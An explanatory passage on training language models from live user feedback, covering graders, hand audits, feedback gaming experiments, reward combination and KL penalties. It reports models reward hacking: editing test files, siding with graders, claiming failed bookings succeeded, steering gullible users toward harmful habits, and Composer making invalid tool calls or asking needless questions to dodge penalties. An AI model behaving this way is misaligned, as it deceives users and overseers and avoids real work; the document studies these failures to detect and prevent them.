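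In a broader comparison, the invented documents concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the other authorities conflicted with each other, which suggests that the later models had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

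The method also gave much larger readings for a model known to cheat. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks that rewarded passing tests, and the model had learned to edit the test files. On short programming tasks, its beliefs about the grader changed its style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, which was trained similarly, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

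The o3 evidence comes from one training run, and the researchers had to rework their documents many times before the method was reliable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up.

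Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs that Anthropic has reported in its own training. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

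*Physics of RL*, an essay that works through a simplified mathematical model of training, hypothesizes that varied training encourages models to work out what the grader rewards. This might happen because variety leaves less practice for narrower tricks. If 10,000 training examples are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a model can practice a trick that works for only one kind on 1,000 examples. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, it can practice that trick on only ten. In either case, it can use all 10,000 to practice working out what the grader rewards.

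In the essay's model, a habit of thinking about the grader could take over from a very rare start if the training was varied enough. The result assumes that this habit gives the AI some advantage and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Ordinary reasoning ability also carries over, so varied training need not favour thinking about the grader. Settling the question will take measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more common. The hypothesis still matters for live feedback, because users bring many different tasks and the developer often scores them all in much the same way.

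### Checks during an update cycle

The developer should freeze the grader during each cycle, including its weights, prompt, rubric and software version. If any of these changes partway through, the developer cannot tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from looser grading. Freezing does not correct the grader's existing errors, though, and training can exploit an error more easily if it stays the same.

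A second grader that never supplies rewards can help expose this. The developer has both graders score the same sample of outputs before and after the update. If the training grader's average rises from 70 to 82 while the second grader's stays at 70, people should read the outputs on which the graders disagree most. If the developer also uses the second grader to choose between checkpoints, it gradually loses its independence, because the chosen checkpoints will include some that happen to suit its errors.

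The second grader should also have a different origin from the first. If two graders each wrongly accept 5% of bad outputs, both will accept only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they make the same errors. Graders from different companies can still share errors, since "Thought process:" fooled Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o. Where possible, the developer should pair graders that use different kinds of evidence, such as a language-model judge and a test that runs the code. The developer can estimate the overlap by counting the errors that both graders make on outputs people have checked.

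Before each cycle, the developer can also run the grader on a fixed set of answers designed to fool it. These should include blank answers, opening lines with no solution after them, padded copies of good answers, confident errors, and code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. This check takes almost no effort, but it finds only the faults that someone has already thought of.

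### How much a hand audit can show

To find other faults, people have to read what the grader accepted. They should draw outputs at random and judge them without seeing the grader's score, which might sway them. If they check 300 accepted outputs and find no errors, the true error rate among accepted outputs could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate $e$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

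$$(1-e)^{300}=0.05,\qquad e=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the precision of admitted feedback is above about 99%. For a sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates the upper bound on the error rate. A clean sample of 60 gives a bound of about 5%, and one of 1,000 gives 0.3%. Finding one error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%.

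These figures assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the bound for a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.2%. The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all accepted outputs, so the rate in a small category can be much higher. If airline bookings make up 5% of the accepted outputs, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and finding no errors in 15 bookings is still consistent with an error rate as high as 18%. The developer should take separate samples from rare or risky tasks, and another from rejected outputs to check whether the grader is penalising good work.

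An audit's result holds only for the grader and the checkpoint that produced the sample. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of accepted outputs, an audit of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it. If each update then doubles the exploit's odds, it will make up about 3% of accepted outputs after five updates and half of them after ten. A loop that updates every five hours would reach that level about two days after a clean audit.

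The developer therefore needs a new audit after every update, which takes a lot of reviewing time when updates are frequent. At three minutes per output, checking 300 takes 15 hours. One compromise is to check 60 outputs after each update and combine the results from five updates. If all 300 outputs contain no errors, the average error rate across the five checkpoints is below about 1%, but the rate for the latest checkpoint alone could still be as high as about 5%. A developer who needs a tighter bound for every update has to hire more reviewers or update less often.

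### When to change the grader

A developer should change the grader when an audit finds an error that training could exploit, or when users bring tasks the grader was not built for. Sometimes a supplier forces the change. Li and colleagues had to replace Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0 as a judge partway through their research because the older model was no longer available. A developer who depends on another company's judge should find out how long that version will be available, or use a judge whose weights they can keep.

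The developer should change the grader only between cycles, and should then re-grade the stored examples that the old grader accepted so that its mistakes don't stay in the training data. The new grader also needs its own traps and hand audit, because fixing one fault can introduce another, as Peng and colleagues' correction for unjustified complaints did.

Scores from a new grader also can't be compared directly with past scores. Suppose the old grader gave release 8 an average of 74 and release 9 an average of 78 on the same fixed set of requests, and the new grader gives release 9 only 71. Release 9 now appears worse than release 8. If the developer has saved every release's outputs on those requests, the new grader can score release 8's outputs too. If it gives them 69, release 9 is still ahead, by 2 points instead of 4.

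A reward model that the developer retrains on new user feedback each cycle needs particular care, because users are reacting to a model that the previous reward model shaped. If they have grown used to long, flattering answers, the new reward model may learn to reward them. The developer can keep retraining this reward model while freezing a separate grader used only for measurement, and have people periodically check that the frozen grader's scores still match human judgments of current outputs.

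## Detecting a model that has learned to win approval instead of doing the task

Even a grader that matches human judgment can reward the wrong thing, because a model can influence the people who judge it. Training reinforces whatever raised the reward, whether that was doing good work, flattering the judge or hiding a mistake. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for winning good ratings by means that don't serve the user.

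A model can learn to game feedback because users sincerely approve of the wrong thing, without an attacker or any plan on the model's part. If a few replies happen to gloss over an error and users rate them higher than honest ones, the update makes such replies more common, and the next update has more of them to reward.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

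| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants support for carrying on | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
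| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model replied to 160 new situations per environment, and another language model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

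This selection can quickly amplify a rare behaviour. If 1% of replies are harmful and users rate those highest, a batch of 160 will contain 1.6 harmful replies on average, and they will make up about 16% of the ten approved examples.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

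### How the model singled out susceptible users

In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most simulated users reward sound advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which for gameable users included a trait such as trusting the chatbot without question. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while advising the others appropriately. This strategy earns the highest total rating because each group gets the replies it rewards.

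The model could learn to identify gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this clue slightly faster than the original one. In another version, the two groups started with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

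Standard tests often missed the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One checks whether a user's suggestion sways the model's answer to a quiz question, and the other checks whether the model praises a poem or argument more when the user likes it. A third test measures toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable, and when only 2% were, the scores matched the original model's. These tests don't include the situations or clues that trigger the behaviour.

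Asking the model to explain itself was not a reliable check either, because its explanation could make harmful advice look well-intentioned. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, it wrote that a restaurant owner needed methamphetamine to keep his job.

### Why safety data and filtering fell short

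The first remedy was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They improved the benchmark scores, though, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to keep harmful conversations out of the training data. Williams and colleagues tried four versions: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that trained on the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

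The judge had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. It still missed much of this steering, because asking about the weather looks harmless on its own.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. A filter removes examples above a threshold and leaves borderline ones in the training data. If users prefer those to honest replies, training moves the model towards the threshold, and some of its new replies will cross it. The filter keeps these out of the next update, but users still receive them. The feedback doesn't push the model back unless the developer also penalises the rejected replies.

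### How much simulated users can prove

An obvious objection is that the researchers observed gaming in settings they had built to reward it. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who approve of harmful replies would be enough to produce gaming, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on annotators' feedback learned to mislead real people in lower-stakes tasks.

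The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model a harmful strategy if that strategy earns approval, even after safety training. It can't show how often feedback gaming happens in a real product. How much this matters for a given product depends on how often its users reward harmful replies.

It also depends on the model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and a separate judge measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but grow in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

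According to further tests, the reversal came from features of the settings, such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer which users were gameable. In the therapy setting, the larger models also earned high ratings with replies that were much less harmful, so a model could please these users without gaming them. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model is safer, or that a result from one product applies to another.

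Most safety benchmark scores measured before training poorly predicted which models would exploit users. The exception was a sycophancy test in the advice setting, where models with safer scores had a smaller gap (correlation −0.87). Model size predicted that gap almost as well, and 11 models are too few to separate the two explanations reliably.

### Do real users reward flattery?

Experiments with people support the idea that agreement earns approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, on average, than non-sycophantic ones. This held both when they read about hypothetical situations and when they talked with the model.

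*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses what training does with such a preference. The direction of the change depends on whether replies that agree with the user's belief receive a higher average reward than replies that don't. With the ideal balance between reward and KL penalty, and a penalty strong enough to keep the change small, the share of agreeing replies to a given request rises by approximately

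$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{disagree}})}{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share before training, the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreement earns 0.1 points more, and $\beta$ is 1, the share rises to about 32%. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the approximation no longer holds. If the rewards differ only by that 0.1, the exact share is about 54%.

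*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and found that preferred replies were, on average, only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Penalizing all agreement would therefore punish many correct replies.

Not all sycophancy comes from feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it in three open models at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

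These results don't rule out live feedback as a cause of sycophancy, because the models learned from fixed datasets rather than from repeated rounds of ratings by the people they were flattering. But they do mean that sycophancy alone doesn't prove a model has learned to game feedback. Developers should measure sycophancy before the first live update and check whether it changes afterward.

Users gave Anthropic's models more thumbs-up than average in conversations with high disempowerment potential, but a reward model does not necessarily have the same bias. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering picks,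 so on these deliberately difficult prompts the reward model neither reproduced the bias in raw ratings nor corrected the behaviour.

### What Composer learned from discarded examples

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to game its feedback in a real product. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, so it never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

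Discarding an example can look neutral, but it gives that outcome a reward of zero. If success earns $a$ points, failure costs $b$, and the chance of success is $p$, then a real attempt earns $pa-(1-p)b$ on average. This is below zero whenever

$$p<\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If success earns one point, failure costs one, and a broken tool call scores zero, a model scores higher on average by making a broken tool call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor deliberately used the same arithmetic to make Tab hold back unwelcome suggestions.

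Discarded examples become more common even though they add nothing to the update. Training lowers the probability of the failures that are kept, and the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so the discarded outputs become more likely. Suppose that on one hard task the model makes a valid but failed attempt 90% of the time and a broken call, which is discarded, 10% of the time. If each update halves the odds of a valid failure relative to a broken call, broken calls will make up 64% of outputs after four updates.

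Training on mathematics problems has produced a similar effect. In one experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), answers had a length limit, and at first about 40% were cut off before reaching a result. When the developers counted these answers as wrong, the share of cut-off answers fell sharply. When the developers instead excluded these answers from training, the model became more accurate on the answers it finished, but it finished fewer and its overall accuracy fell. The developers call this a form of reward hacking, and their final training counted cut-off answers as failures.

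In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ignoring cut-off answers also made a coding model's outputs grow longer faster. However, they got their best results by ignoring only some of the cut-off answers that were neither wrong nor repetitive. Long answers can be useful, and counting every unfinished one as a failure discourages them. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor kept overlong attempts in Composer 2's training because it saw no benefit from leaving them out in small tests.

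The same problem affects the rules for admitting user feedback. If training penalises rejected replies but leaves out those that draw an ambiguous reaction, such as "thanks anyway", the model can escape the penalty by drawing such reactions. This doesn't apply if the model only imitates accepted examples, because an excluded reply then has no advantage over a rejected one. The developer should still leave out reactions that can't be interpreted, but should count them after every update. When the model causes the exclusion, as with a broken tool call, the outcome should usually count as a failure.

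Composer's second exploit was harder to correct because it involved asking the user questions, which is sometimes the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, so the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It has not published the old or new reward formula.

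### When real users expose a trick

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users object because they want their work done. Cursor can then use each attempted hack, like a bug report, to improve the training system.

This argument is good when users can see the failure. A programmer soon notices if an agent keeps asking questions instead of editing, and can complain. Even then, someone has to connect the complaints to the reward, and the complaints may never reach training if the system has discarded the examples they refer to.

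The argument is weaker when users can't see what happened, as with a failed booking, or when they discover the harm only after the rating. It fails when they enjoy the behaviour, as with flattery, because they then approve of it instead of reporting it. User feedback also offers little protection to a small group whose complaints are lost among everyone else's. Jackson and colleagues themselves require that the reward truly capture what users want, a condition that isn't met where feedback gaming occurs.

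### Tracking behaviour that the reward leaves out

Reward can rise because the model is doing better work or because it is gaming the reward, so the developer also needs to count things that the reward does not measure. The developer can get many of these counts from product logs, without a language-model judge.

| What to count | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Examples excluded from training, by reason | The model is producing outcomes that escape a penalty |
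| Requests that end in an edit, a question or a refusal | It is avoiding difficult work |
| Tool errors that the reply mentions | It is hiding failures |
| Users who drop their original request | It is talking them out of tasks it can't complete |

Someone also has to look for new habits, because some changes are impossible to predict. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. At another point, the model used the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct such habits, but the model can exploit each new reward too.

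An unusual count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove gaming. For example, a model may ask more questions because users are sending vaguer requests. To check, the developer can give the old and new models the same set of clear requests and the same set of ambiguous ones. If the new model asks more questions about the clear requests than the old model does, it is probably avoiding work. Cursor has a test for the opposite fault, in which the model edits code when it should only answer a question.

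### Comparing groups of users

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a harmful kind of reply, and 1% of all conversations are harmful before an update. After the update, the rate is 50% among the susceptible users and still 1% among everyone else. The overall rate is then

$$0.02\times 0.50+0.98\times 0.01=0.0198$$

so the average has moved only from 1% to about 2%. If the developer reads 1,000 random conversations from before the update and 1,000 from after it, they should expect about 10 harmful ones in the first sample and 20 in the second. A difference of that size could plausibly be chance. If they instead read 100 conversations with susceptible users from each period, they should expect one harmful conversation before the update and 50 after it.

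An imperfect judge makes the change even harder to see. If the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations but also flags 5% of harmless ones, the share of all conversations it flags rises only from 5.8% to 6.5%, even though the share among susceptible users rises from 5.8% to 42.5%.

It is hard to know which users to compare. The developer can start with groups that raise concern, such as people who mention a crisis or addiction, and with categories already in the logs, such as language, task and product settings. Inferring that someone is vulnerable raises privacy problems, so the developer should limit access to these labels. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 groups and a 5% significance threshold, about two or three will appear to have changed by chance, so the developer should check any apparent change on new conversations.

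OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how useful such a comparison can be. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, which did not look especially alarming at the time. When the increase continued with GPT-5.4, the company compared users by the personality they had chosen for the chatbot. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

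The goblin mentions came from a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, not from users' ratings. OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that setting. A habit rewarded in one setting can therefore spread to others, so a developer should keep checking settings that seemed unaffected at first.

The favourite-colour experiment shows that a model can use clues that no developer would think to check. Developers can look for such clues by giving the old and new models the same stored requests, finding those where the replies worsened most, and checking what the users have in common. Using the same requests also avoids mistaking a change in users for a change in the model. In the Claude feedback that *Who's in Charge?* analysed, disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but the researchers could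 not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

If the developer suspects that the model is reacting to a particular clue, they can test this by changing only that detail. Williams and colleagues gave a trained model two nearly identical therapy cases that differed in the user's character traits, and the model gave harmful advice only to the gullible user. Staff can write such pairs for a live product, so no vulnerable user has to take part.

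### Reading samples from the training data

The developer should also read conversations from the distribution the model trained on, because they contain the situations and clues that trigger the behaviour. An outside evaluator without those conversations may miss the behaviour. A language-model judge can help find overt harm, but Williams and colleagues' judges often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings, so people need to read some of the conversations that the judge passed.

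A random sample shows how common a known problem is. To find new problems, reviewers should also read the highest-rated replies, the examples that training excluded, and conversations where users gave up their original request. They need to see the tool logs as well as the text because, without the logs, a false claim that a booking succeeded looks like good service.

Comparing replies to the same task can then show which reward is responsible. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. A developer can run the same comparison for any suspicious habit, such as asking unnecessary questions or failing to mention an error.

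After finding the cause, the developer has to correct the reward and remove affected examples from later models' training data. OpenAI did both, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the habit again when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress it.

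## Combining signals and limiting how far one update can move the model

A live model usually trains on several rewards at once, because no single signal covers everything its developer wants. The developer has to decide how much each reward counts. They also have to decide how far any one update may move the model, since every mixture contains some errors.

### Ways to combine rewards

The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which the developer multiplies each reward $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and trains on the total:

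$$R=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n$$

Adding a reward to this sum reduces the influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, and the model can give either a plain reply that scores 0.8 for helpfulness or a warm one that scores 0.6. The weighted scores are 0.56 and 0.42, so training favours the plain reply. The developer then adds a reward for warmth with a weight of 0.3, on which the plain reply scores 0.2 and the warm one 0.8. The totals are now 0.62 and 0.66, so training favours the warm reply, even though it is less helpful.

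Rewards can compete even when they don't conflict, because many training methods limit the total size of an update. Some divide the combined reward by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. If the rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, the pull of reward $i$ after this division is proportional to

$$\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}}$$

With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the figure for helpfulness is 0.92. Adding a third reward with a weight of 0.3 lowers it to 0.86. OpenAI named a weakened primary reward as one cause of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

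GRPO does this division within each group of attempts at a task, which can also discard information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt earns neither reward and the other earns one, the rescaled scores are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if the better attempt had earned both. The paper's method, also called GDPO, rescales each reward separately before adding them, so an attempt that earns both gets twice the credit of one that earns a single reward.

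Weights are also an unreliable way to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, because keeping answers short was easy enough that the model did it at all three weights.

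The researchers got better results from a hard constraint that gave the length reward only to correct answers, so the model gained nothing from a short wrong answer. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A constraint like this still depends on the grader that enforces it, and the model learns nothing from the extra reward on tasks where it never meets the condition.

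### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han and colleagues on Meta's chatbot team took a third approach and gave each reward its own set of prompts. They used the helpfulness reward on general instructions and reasoning questions, the safety reward on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the heart reward on messages from real users. This mostly keeps each reward model to the kind of request it can judge, which matters because the heart model penalises proper refusals. But all three rewards change the same weights, so behaviour learned on one set of prompts can appear on the others.

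The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three versions, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3, while the weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A KL penalty limited how far each version could move from the original model. Meta gave the three versions to different users, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

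| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The interval for the larger increase is about 19% to 37%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many. Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

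Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The score came from a reward model trained on pairs of replies, and such a model converts the difference between two scores into a probability that one reply is preferred. A typical gap of 0.25 gives the reply from the version without the heart reward about a 56% chance of being preferred. The gap of 0.07 at the lower heart weight gives it about a 52% chance.

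The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the kinds of conversation where users already left most hearts. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. The extra hearts are therefore mainly evidence of a more likeable tone.

The model had also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data. With the highest heart weight, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered one user's repeated gibberish with a farewell every time. The researchers saw such obvious cases only at that weight, but the use of "bye" nearly tripled even at the lower weight. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the reward.

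Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and judged 0.1 a healthy balance. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, since a goodbye is helpful only when the user is leaving. The same kind of constraint worked for Liu and colleagues, but Meta had not tested it on hearts.

### When a rising reward stops helping

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the measured reward after true quality has started to fall. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), they found that true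 reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then levelled off or fell.

The early gains are real because the small reward model scores ordinary outputs roughly correctly. Further training selects outputs that the reward model overrates, and these become more common as the model being trained moves away from the outputs that people, or the large model, compared.

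Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, the improvement $\Delta$ over the original model is at most roughly

$$\Delta\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much quality varies between responses, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a typical request. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving the model further cannot raise this limit, and the model may start to exploit errors in the reward.

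If $p$ is 1%, $\log(pM)$ is 4.6 for 10,000 comparisons and 9.2 for a million. A hundred times as much feedback therefore doubles the useful distance and raises the maximum improvement by about 41%. Adding 1,000 comparisons to the first 10,000 extends the distance by only about 0.1, so a developer who collects a little more feedback each day has little reason to let the model move much further each day.

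In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward closely followed the predicted curve, though in several experiments a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. A large reward model supplied the preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a model. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how slowly the limit should grow than for setting its exact value.

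How an imperfect reward affects true quality depends on whether its errors favour the outputs that training makes more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality, instead of rising and then falling, can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

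A sharp rise in the gradient, which measures how strongly training is pushing on the weights, may be a sign that a model is exploiting flaws in its reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that models often exploit narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the output causes a large change in the score. In one run with a language-model judge, the gradient grew sharply just as true accuracy collapsed. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse. Their theory doesn't cover errors spread evenly over many outputs, such as a general preference for warmth.

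### How a small bias compounds

A KL penalty limits each update relative to a reference model, so its long-term effect depends on whether that reference stays fixed. Suppose 20% of a model's replies flatter the user, and the reward gives flattering replies 0.1 points more than the others. Let $d$ be this advantage and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. As in the earlier formula, the ideal update multiplies each reply's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. The rescaling cancels when one divides the share of flattering replies by the share of other replies, which gives the odds of flattery:

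$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\exp(d/\beta)$$

A 20% share means odds of 0.25. With $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is $\exp(0.2)$, or about 1.22. The new odds are 0.305, so the share rises to about 23%, which a developer could easily miss or accept.

If the updated model then becomes the reference for the next update, the same multiplier applies again. After $n$ updates,

$$\text{odds}_n=0.25\times\exp(0.2n)$$

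The share is about 40% after five updates, 65% after ten and 93% after twenty. At one update every five hours, ten updates take about two days and have the same effect as a single update with $\beta=0.05$. A penalty that looks strict in each cycle can therefore be ten times weaker over the whole series.

If every update uses the original model as the reference, the ideal result depends only on that model and the reward. The odds are $0.25\times\exp(0.2)$ after both the first update and the hundredth, a share of about 23%.

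Checking only the KL divergence between successive versions would miss the problem. In this example, each update has a divergence of at most 0.005 from the previous version, but after ten updates the divergence from the original is 0.47. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the total divergence after several small steps in the same direction is larger than the sum of their individual divergences. The developer should therefore also limit the distance from an older version.

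The calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal balance each time and that the advantage never changes. Users may tire of flattery, which would slow its growth, or come to expect it, which would speed it up. A fixed reference gives less protection if the reward changes. If a retrained reward model raised the advantage from 0.1 to 0.5, the share would reach 40% even with the original model as the reference.

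### The cost of a fixed anchor

Anchoring a model to a reference limits good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose a model checks its own code in 1% of tasks, and the reward correctly gives this habit an extra point. With $\beta=0.5$, the share cannot exceed about 7% if the reference is fixed, but it reaches about 80% after three updates if the reference moves. The developer can weaken the penalty instead, but this also weakens the protection against bias.

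*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can also let training stall. In the paper's example, the original model needs at most six attempts, on average, to find the best answer. A standard form of reinforcement learning raises the average reward but makes the best answer extremely rare, so progress stalls for a very long time. A penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement starts to pull the model back only when the best answer has almost vanished. The paper's remedy is a strong penalty with a reference that the developer repeatedly resets to the latest model.

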